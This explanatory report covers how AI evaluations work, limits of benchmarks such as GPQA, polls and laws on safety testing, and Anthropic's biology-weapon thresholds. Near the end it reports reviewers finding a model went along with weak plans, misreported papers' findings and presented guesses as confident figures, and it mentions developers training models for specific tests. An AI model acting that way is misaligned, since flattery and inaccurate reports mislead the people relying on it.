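# What people want AI evaluations to tell them, and where evaluations fall short

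## What is an AI evaluation, and what can one result show?

An AI evaluation is a systematic test or study of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has when people use it. The model is the trained program, and the system is the model together with the tools, instructions and filters around it. Companies evaluate models before releasing them and quote the results in advertising. Lawmakers have begun to rely on evaluations too. The European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to sort models by risk, according to *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University guide for policymakers (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025).

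People outside the field usually want evaluation results to answer a practical question, such as whether a model is safe or can do somebody's job. An evaluation mostly produces a narrower result, often a percentage score on a particular set of tasks. Answering the practical question takes evidence beyond the score, and quite often nobody has collected it.

### The basic terms

*Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025) defines evaluations as tests of models' "capabilities, tendencies, or behavioral profiles". It is a talk about the work of a team at RAND, an American research institute, that tests AI models with government readers in mind. This definition covers only the model itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also counts studies of how a model affects the people who use it. The two kinds of evaluation can give different results. For example, a chatbot may recite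 a laboratory protocol correctly without helping a would-be attacker, who could find the same protocol with one web search.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare many models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as its worked example. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems, and an answer counts as right only if it matches the answer key exactly.

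Capability means what a model can do when someone sets it up to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". The definition includes that condition because models can fail for reasons other than inability. In an example from AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an AI agent (a model that acts through software over many steps) loses marks on a web task because it runs into a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The agent may have been able to do the task itself.

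Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate people will probably do worse at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest. The paper also presents tests for risk aversion and for "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. It finds that the performance of systems with similar capabilities differed predictably when their propensities differed. Most testing so far has measured capability, but many safety questions are about propensity. For example, testing whether a model could write a convincing lie doesn't show whether it lies to its users, which needs a separate test.

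Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing effort that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance, and it can change a score considerably. On Vals AI's leaderboard for *GPQA Diamond*, a science test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 85.86 percent with its "thinking" mode on and 79.55 percent with it off. In this kind of mode, a model uses extra computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with large gains on complex reasoning tasks. But it doesn't always help. One version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored five points lower on the same test with thinking on. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular setup, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says evaluation reports should document the elicitation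 procedure.

An evaluation is first-party when the developer tests its own model and third-party when anyone else does. Reuel reports in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that Anthropic's launch figures for Opus 4.5 included 87 percent on GPQA. Vals AI's third-party result was 85.86 percent, a difference of about two of the 198 questions that Vals AI uses. Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs for models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most agreed closely. So at least on this test, developers' scores are mostly accurate, and the harder problem is how people interpret them.

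### RAND's ladder of methods

Wei describes the available methods as a ladder with four rungs. Each rung resembles real-world AI use more closely than the one below it, and requires more money, time and expert labour.

Realistic evaluations are expensive partly because they are harder to grade. In multiple-choice tests, the least realistic kind, the model picks a letter and a program checks it. Experts have to write the questions once, and after that the test is cheap to run on every new model. Open-ended questions are a step more realistic. The model writes its own answer, so guessing helps much less, but a person or another program may have to judge wording that the answer key didn't anticipate.

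In a long task, as Wei describes it, a model works towards a complex goal through many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute, which developed the format, has the model write instructions for a person to follow. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, gives the example of explaining how to engineer a petunia that resists a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants. A good answer runs to more than 3,000 tokens (word fragments), about ten times the length of an ordinary benchmark answer. The institute expects that a human expert would need several hours to write a perfect one.

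No answer key covers that, so domain experts wrote a rubric with scores from 0 to 10. A language model applied it ten times to each answer, and the median became the final score. The automated grader was still more lenient than human experts, who rechecked a small sample of the answers it had judged workable and marked down more than 70 percent of them. A common reason was that the answer relied on a generic vector (the DNA carrier that delivers the new gene) where the rubric required a named one. It's not obvious which judgment was right, since the rubric may have been too strict. Resolving such questions takes several rounds of expert time, and Pencharz and colleagues say that little of the effort carries over to the next task.

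At the top of the ladder is the human uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Here the cost is mostly people. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies or were running them. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Someone has to recruit those participants, allow for how practised they already are with AI, and keep the comparison group away from chatbots for the duration, which may be weeks. Meanwhile the company that supplies the model may update it without telling anyone. And if a reviewer asks how a newer model would have done, the team can't just run the study again, because it would need a fresh group of people. (The name is also a little unfortunate, as Paskov and colleagues admit,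 since some uplift studies find no uplift.)

The cheaper tests also become less informative as models improve. By September 2026, the best GPQA Diamond score on Vals AI's list was 95.45 percent, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models because scores had so little room to rise. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology benchmark tasks also no longer yield useful information, although a harder group of tasks still separates one model from another.

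Some researchers test AI on large software projects instead of standard benchmarks. Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic used Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and the result could compile the Linux kernel. This is about as realistic as a software test gets, but it covers only one project.

### Construct validity and external validity

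*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts a ruler, which measures length directly, with AI benchmarks, which indirectly measure abstract qualities that have no definite metric. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues illustrate low construct validity with a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could do very well on those questions and still make mistakes with larger numbers. Its score would therefore be poor evidence of general skill with arithmetic.

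External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test, with other people or in other conditions. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study AI in legal work but recruited law students, because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Even if the result is right about law students, it may not hold for a partner with twenty years' experience, and running the same experiment more carefully would not show whether it does.

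Both kinds of validity apply to a particular conclusion drawn from a test, not to the test as a whole, so the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and nearly worthless for another. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the research paper behind the Stanford guide, quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl from 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

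Bean and colleagues checked how much attention benchmark makers pay to this, in the largest such study in the literature covered here. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers picked the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the quality being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

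| Shortcoming | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the quality under test | 21.8% |
| A definition, but a contested one | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| No complete real-world tasks | more than 90% |
| Items drawn only from readily accessible datasets | 12.3% |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% |
| No evidence offered for construct validity | 46.6% |
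| No comparison with human performance | 67.6% |

The 84 percent is probably the most worrying figure for anyone who reads league tables, because without an estimate of uncertainty they can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or just a lucky run.

The exact percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so a different panel would have produced somewhat different numbers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and it stops in 2024. A benchmark can also be good even if its paper doesn't justify it. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, even though models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original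 questions were in their training data. They are more doubtful about treating a GSM8K score as a measure of "logical reasoning".

### Does a high GPQA score mean that a model reasons like an expert?

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that policymakers ask three questions about any statement of what an AI model can do: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their main example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), the science test mentioned above.

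In everyday words, the claim is that a model "reasons like an expert". Developers put it a little more carefully. Anthropic's launch table for Opus 4.5 presented the 87 percent as a score for "graduate-level reasoning", and Reuel notes that many other developers use GPQA the same way. Both claims are about a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly. "Gets 87 percent of these questions right" would instead be a claim about a criterion, something a tester can count.

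GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65 percent right. Vals AI uses the "diamond" subset, 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. One diamond question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second, and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. Short-lived states don't have precisely defined energies, and only one of the four options is larger than the resulting uncertainty. A model that has learned the relevant formula needs about one line of arithmetic to answer the question.

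The prompt tells the model to reason step by step, but a short program checks only the answer letter at the end. Muddled reasoning that ends in the right letter scores the same as flawless reasoning, and random guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right.

How well a test result supports a claim depends on how broad the claim is. Salaudeen and colleagues find that GPQA mostly supports the claim that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They are more doubtful about extending the claim to graduate-level questions across specialised science, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. They consider the claim that a model can reason at graduate level in general largely unsupported.

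A model's 95 percent against PhD experts' 65 percent doesn't show that the model is far ahead, because the scores come from different sets of questions. The experts' score comes from the full set of 448 questions, and the model's from the diamond subset, which the test's makers selected partly because experts had answered those questions correctly.

*Measurement to Meaning* describes how researchers could test whether GPQA scores reflect reasoning ability. They could check whether the scores rise and fall with results on other reasoning tests, including ones outside science, and whether they predict performance on real graduate exams. They would also need to separate reasoning from memorised knowledge, for instance with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the distinct abilities behind a set of scores.

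Some models may well reason like experts, but the evidence would have to come from other tests. It is also reasonable to worry less about constructs when a score is used only for prediction. If GPQA scores reliably predicted exam results, a university could use them for that purpose without settling what "reasoning" is. *Measurement to Meaning* accepts this kind of use, but someone has to check the prediction, and the original GPQA paper contains no such check.

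Reuel imagines two people reading that Claude scored 87 percent on GPQA. One wants to know whether Claude can help with high-school homework, and the score is fairly encouraging for science homework. The other wants Claude to write a research paper, and GPQA has no task like that.

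## Who puts questions to evaluations, and which do they ask most?

Nobody seems to have counted the questions that people want AI evaluations to answer, so any ranking has to rely on indirect evidence: what the public tells pollsters, what lawmakers require developers to test and publish, what journalists write about, and how people say they choose a model. This evidence is patchy, but it suggests that the public and lawmakers care a lot about whether someone independent has checked the most powerful models for danger, while people who work with AI mainly want to know whether a model can do their particular task. Many people also fear that AI will take jobs, but they hardly ever ask for a test of that risk.

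Researchers could count which questions people ask most. Osman and Cosstick (2025), in *Understanding UK policymakers’ evidence needs through policy questions*, studied the evidence that British policymakers requested between 2019 and 2023 to see whether the same topics recurred across departments. Two Canadian research institutes, Mila and CIFAR, have started work more closely related to AI evaluations. Their short survey form, *Identifying Gaps in Policymaker Needs*, asks Canadian policymakers what they need to know about AI developments and risks.

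*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) scans the literature and finds that much evaluation research starts with a model and a way it might fail, then picks tasks that would expose the failure. It calls this a "supply-side bias" and proposes starting with the tasks foreign-policy staff need help with, then comparing staff who use AI with the institution's current way of doing the job. A foreign ministry would probably find that more useful than a ranking of models, but evaluators would first have to ask the ministry which tasks those are.

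### Twelve interviews about reading test results

The closest thing to a direct record of what people ask of evaluations is a set of interviews in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). Between February and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 12 people (the abstract says ten) about what to include in a tool they were building to show AI test results with the context needed to interpret them. The interview guide included a question close to the one in this section's title: "When you look at evaluation results, what are you trying to decide?"

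The paper reports the answers as general themes and doesn't list the decisions. All the policy interviewees wanted to know whether a score had been reported by the developer or by someone independent. Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy interviewees asked whether an outsider could rerun the test. It was mainly policy interviewees who asked whether the documentation was complete enough to interpret the score. Both groups asked whether scores from different sources were comparable.

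These questions are all about whether to believe a result, not about the model itself. The set-up pushed the interviewees in this direction, because people who are helping to design a label for test results will naturally talk about labelling, though these may also be the questions such readers care about most. The sample is also unusual, and legislators might well have asked blunter questions. The researchers found the interviewees through their own networks. Of the five with a policy role, three ran evaluations at government agencies or led a team that did, one was a policy assistant in European politics, and one was the head of policy at a non-profit.

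The policy interviewees agreed that people in government have little time and need a clear takeaway. So the tool has a plain-language mode, which flags a missing technical setting with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, goes further in its guide for policymakers, arguing that they need to know how far anyone can trust and verify a number, and who vouches for it. This is a view about what policymakers should ask, so it's weak evidence of what they do ask. The guide also warns readers not to conclude from the data that a model "is the safest", which suggests that some people want to draw that conclusion.

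### What the public tells pollsters

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the poll closest to the subject, surveyed 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19. It asked how far they supported requiring the developers of the most powerful systems to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing". Eighty-nine percent supported this, including about 55 percent who supported it strongly. The same share wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before release, and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a system found to pose a risk.

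The figures probably overstate support for disclosure a little. The four published answers to the disclosure question add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for people who weren't sure, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing to more openness. Another question in the same survey asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. It let them say they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion, and 56 percent did. Of the rest, about twice as many chose the government as chose Anthropic. Nearly everyone wants companies to publish safety results, but many of the same people may not feel able to judge them. Some of the support for disclosure may reflect a wish for someone competent to examine the results.

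An earlier Gallup survey had a similar result. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72 percent of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while 48 percent wanted the government to run them and 37 percent wanted the companies themselves to. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. Because two pollsters found this preference with differently worded questions, independent testing is the best-supported public demand in this area.

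The other polls mostly record worries:

- Of the 5,119 US adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 63 percent said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and 71 percent expected it to make their personal information less secure.
- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) covers 1,330 US citizens, surveyed in February and March. Among those with jobs, 41 percent were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. In the full sample, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.
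- In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025.

Turning a worry into a question for an evaluator takes some guesswork. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may want to know how fast test scores are rising, or may just be tired of seeing chatbots in so many apps. Testers can check whether a model reveals personal details from its training data, but the threat to people's information presumably also depends on how companies collect and store it, which no test of a model would show. Annenberg also found that only 14 percent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs, a subject on which benchmarks provide little information.

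Gallup came closer to an evaluator's question when it asked whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. In 2026, Americans still rated AI below people on every task that Gallup had also asked about in 2023. The share who said AI was worse fell by seven points for driving a car and by five points for giving medical advice, with most of the shift going to "about as well". Researchers could test all of these comparisons, but Gallup asked people what they believed, so it's unclear how many would want such tests.

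How people use chatbots may show what they want to know from evaluations better than their fears do. About half of US adults in Pew's survey used chatbots, 20 percent got medical advice from them and 10 percent used them for emotional support. Those who got medical advice have an interest in whether the answers are right, but it is still an inference that they would look for that in an evaluation.

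All of these polls are American, so they can't show which questions matter most in, say, India or Germany.

### What laws require and what officials say

Laws are better evidence than polls in one respect, because anyone who drafts a testing requirement has to decide what the test is for. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, lists four dangers that developers should always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. Developers report most of the detail to the European Commission's AI Office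 and don't have to publish it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts more weight on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model (one trained with a very large amount of computing power), it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

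So these rules are mostly about whether a model could contribute to a disaster, and in California also about who checked. They barely cover jobs, or whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. Once those rules apply, suppliers will have to state in the instructions how accurate the system is. These laws don't perfectly reflect what lawmakers wanted to know, because companies lobby over the wording and legislators tend to leave out things they think nobody can test.

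Surveys of officials show broader concerns. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and another 504 in 2023. Most expected AI to increase surveillance (83 percent) and misinformation (69 percent) by 2050. On local jobs, 48 percent expected a decrease and 17 percent an increase. Most also backed regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair (72 percent) and audits of hiring systems for bias (52 percent). Of these questions, only the one about audits clearly describes a test.

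In the same survey, 52 percent of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent felt adequately informed. That suggests an unmet need for information, though Hatz and colleagues didn't establish what kind. But more than half of the officials thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. The answers are more than three years old, and local officials may have different priorities from national lawmakers.

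Researchers have their own ideas about what policymakers need. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* emphasises early warning, because institutions adapt slowly and benefit from seeing what AI agents can do some time before those abilities are in wide use. Its example is Anthropic's work on finding software vulnerabilities with AI, which could prompt the operators of critical infrastructure to adopt AI for defence sooner. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to describe test conditions in enough detail for readers to judge how far the result applies elsewhere. Both recommendations seem sensible, but neither comes from a survey of policymakers.

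### What journalists ask, as users and as reporters

Journalists both use AI tools and explain them to the public, and the two roles lead to different questions. There is much better evidence about what they ask as users. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a day-long workshop with 23 journalism practitioners at a US university. Most worked in or with newsrooms, as reporters, editors, engineers or strategists, and five were academics. In small groups, they discussed how they would test AI on six kinds of work, including summarising and fact-checking, and against six values, including accuracy and transparency.

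They wanted to know "how well the model worked for the exact task". This was demanding even for summaries, because the criteria depend on how the summary will be used. Length and appeal matter when it is for readers, while bias and source attribution matter more when a reporter will use it for research. Some participants also said that an internal tool could be less accurate than one whose output goes straight to the public. A score reported without these details was less likely to convince them.

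Some of them wanted a standard benchmark for the whole industry, which could help a newsroom decide whether to adopt a new model. Many others preferred a "cookbook", a set of methods that each newsroom could adapt. Li and colleagues built a small prototype of this, with three documents that contain runnable code, each based on a published news story and the data behind it. One uses a *Washington Post* investigation into reports of unwanted sexual behaviour on several apps. A reporter can change the prompt or the model, run the test and get a rough estimate of the cost.

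The organisers deliberately invited people with experience of generative AI, so the workshop's findings probably reflect confident users more than a typical newsroom. They also cover very little of what reporters want to know when a company announces that its new model has done well on a test.

Studies of news coverage give some indirect evidence of what people ask. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify 12,385 articles describing negative effects of AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 25 percent (Israel) to 45 percent (South Africa) of each country's articles, and malicious use in 31 to 39 percent. Failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, the category closest to what most safety tests examine, were less common, with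 the highest shares in Israel (21 percent) and the US (20 percent). The sample leaves out most paywalled articles, so it may not represent the outlets that policymakers read.

The American articles also show that "is it safe?" can mean different things. In coverage of safety and failures, outlets on the left tended to write about unreliable systems and guardrails that break easily, while outlets on the right wrote more about dangerous capabilities and possible human extinction. An evaluation that reassured one group's readers might be irrelevant to the other's.

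The gloomy tone of American coverage of AI may not reflect a demand for more safety testing, because a good part of the caution seems to come from how North American news is written in general. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the implied lesson of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were about 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to five points after adjusting for the articles' negative tone. North American articles about other subjects were more likely to be negative than those about AI (41 percent against 33 percent).

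Neither study sorted articles by whether they reported a test result, so it remains unknown how often journalists cover AI evaluations or what they ask about them. Felix Simon, a researcher quoted in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, has noticed that journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. In the same article, the journalism professor Marisa Porto says that follow-up reporting is missing, and her first example of a neglected question is "Did the product actually work?" *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* also criticizes articles that cite a study for something it didn't find.

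The research on whether reporters are too deferential is mixed. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* (2018) found that a third of articles were based on industry sources, nearly twice as many as were based on academic ones. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that a later study of leading newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil found more critical coverage than people had assumed. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) may help explain the difference. The 208 articles it examined, published in three big American newspapers in 2021 and 2022, were cautious overall but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. If that still holds, which questions readers see answered depends partly on whom reporters interview. But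 all this coverage dates from 2024 or earlier, and newsrooms may have changed their habits since.

### When is a benchmark enough for a decision?

People who build or choose AI systems are the only group researchers have asked at some length about benchmarks. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the US in September 2024: eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. The product group included a nurse and a venture capitalist as well as engineers. Everyone used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed over whether a better score was enough to act on.

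Researchers often needed to know only whether a model or method was better than earlier ones. One interviewee said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy work needed to know whether a model was good enough. A low score could rule a model out, and one interviewee called a very bad result a "hammer blow" to a project, but a high score was seldom enough to settle a decision. A software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark, and a scientist working on products said that launching on that basis made him nervous.

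An engineer in the study compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. Several interviewees had built their own tests for the uses they cared about. One company's chief technology officer had found no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, and his team checked the model's output by hand because the differences that mattered were too subtle for an automated test. Interviewees in all three areas said benchmarks should supplement human judgement, not replace it.

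The sample was small, with only 19 people, at least 16 of them men, and models have changed greatly since 2024. But the basic complaint probably still mostly applies, because improving a model doesn't make a general test more like a particular job. The journalists in Li and colleagues' workshop had much the same complaint.

Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers behind the interviews, later described the two uses of a score as a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, and a certificate. *Compass and certificate* gives the example of ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. When researchers wrote a fresh version of the test, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order stayed almost the same. The old results were therefore still a good compass for choosing between those models, but would have misled anyone who needed a certificate that a model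 reached a given level of accuracy. Koyejo adds that rankings don't always hold up so well, for instance when some developers have trained their models specifically for the test.

This also helps to explain why regulators ask for more than companies do. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot project, but a regulator often can't and has to decide beforehand, using evidence from developers who know what standard they have to meet. If the regulator is wrong, most of the harm falls on other people.

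People also ask which model is best. Chan says in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that people use developers' published scores to decide which company is ahead and often which model to use. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup, for *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), that poor benchmarks survive because people want to compare new models with earlier ones. These are informed observations without survey data behind them. Companies may also create some of the interest in rankings, since people who see evaluations mainly as launch-day rankings will naturally ask which model came first. According to Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers compare models, and the developers choose which benchmarks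 to highlight.

### The questions by audience

In the table, "measured" means members of an audience asked for this kind of evidence themselves, in an interview, poll or workshop, or wrote it into law. "Inferred" means the demand is a guess based on their worries, news coverage or what experts think they need. A dash means none of the evidence above bears on the point, though people may still ask about it.

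| Question | Public | Policymakers and officials | Journalists | People choosing or building models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model safe enough to release? | Inferred: 80% want a power to block risky systems | Measured: laws require risk assessments | Inferred from coverage of AI risks | Measured, mainly for safety-critical products |
| Who ran the tests, and can others check them? | Measured as a policy preference: 89% want disclosure and independent review | Measured: California's law and interviews | Inferred from critics of AI coverage | Measured: interviewees want to know if others can rerun a test |
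| Can it do my particular task? | Inferred from everyday use, such as medical advice | Inferred from research on foreign-policy work | Measured: workshop | Measured: interviews |
| Will it behave in use as it did in the test? | – | Measured in a few interviews | Inferred: critics want more follow-up reporting | Measured: interviews |
| Which model is better? | Inferred from experts' remarks | Measured in a few interviews | Measured: some want a shared benchmark | Measured: interviews |
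| Will it replace workers? | Inferred: 79% expect fewer US jobs | Inferred: 48% of local officials expect fewer local jobs | Inferred from coverage of economic harm | – |
| What does it do to privacy, fairness and society? | Inferred: 71% expect less secure personal data | Partly measured: 52% of local officials back bias audits in hiring | Inferred from coverage of social harms | – |
| How fast is AI improving? | Inferred: 63% say it is advancing too quickly | Inferred: researchers say officials need early warning | – | Measured for researchers, who track progress on benchmarks |

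## Is this model safe enough to release?

No evaluation can show that a model is safe. Developers of the most capable models list the dangerous things a model might help someone do, test for each, and set a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk that requires a particular response. If a model crosses it, they usually add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or limits on who may use it. The decision is therefore mostly about who gets the model and with what protections, and test results settle only part of it.

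Biological weapons are the most useful example, because there are published thresholds, benchmark scores and a large randomised trial to compare.

### How Anthropic sets its biology thresholds

Anthropic follows a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. The first version dates from September 2023, and the company revised it three times between late April and early July 2026 alone.

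Two of its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. The higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons. A model crosses it if the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

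Each threshold rests on a risk model, a stated chain of steps by which a measured ability could lead to real harm. The chains for the science graduate and the well-funded team need different tests. A model that patiently explains standard laboratory work might help the graduate a great deal but be nearly useless to the team, which already knows how to do that work.

Developers report the results in a system card, a document published with the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its strongest models of 2026, includes five sets of automated biology tests, each with a cut-off for what the company considers a notable result.

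| Automated test | Threshold | Cut-off | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA design for ten pathogens | CB-1 | All criteria met for all ten | Met for one |
| RNA design and prediction | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Passed on both parts |
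| Predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | CB-2 | A standard protein-modelling program | Passed |

The model passed four of the five, including both that bear on the higher threshold. Anthropic still concluded that it had not crossed CB-2.

Anthropic treats the two CB-2 tests as early indicators, since designing a sequence is only one part of a long research programme. The cut-offs are also less exact than they appear. Of the two previous models, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's original version of the virology questions (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the updated version (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic considers differences of this size meaningless. It also plans to drop the DNA test, because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't.

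Results also depend on how much help a model gets. On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing time, roughly what the human participants had. In a second version, it had a day and eight graded attempts by an earlier model to learn from, and it improved on every measure. An attacker with time and money would presumably work under conditions closer to the second version.

### Where judgement takes over

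For the CB-2 decision, Anthropic relied heavily on people. Experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0, no better than a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. (Averaging those three ratings wouldn't tell anyone much.)

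Anthropic also commissioned an exercise with a benign goal, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to write a research plan. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

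Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely closed the gap in this exercise, which someone worried about CB-2 could take as a sign that the model was already replacing scarce expertise. But Anthropic points out that specialists still caught technical problems the model had missed. The threshold also concerns a whole weapons programme, which is much more than a plan written in 16 hours.

The model's weaknesses, which would be serious in a specialist, decided the matter. According to the reviewers, it rarely proposed anything new, went along with weak plans until someone challenged them, sometimes misreported what a paper had found, and presented guesses as confident figures. But most of the reviewers used an earlier version of the model without its safety training, because the ordinary version tends to refuse such requests. Anthropic suspects that these faults were somewhat worse in the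 earlier version, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the conclusion.

Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees, but describes the process as gathering data and then going by "vibes", and asks what higher number would have changed the decision. In a new exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' plans, up from 8.4 for another recent Claude model. Yet no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and it's hard to say how to weigh these two results together. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

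A threshold's wording can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that the May 2026 revision introduced the comparison with world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be, but the new wording seems to describe a higher threshold. The experts' ratings would have been harder to dismiss under the old wording.

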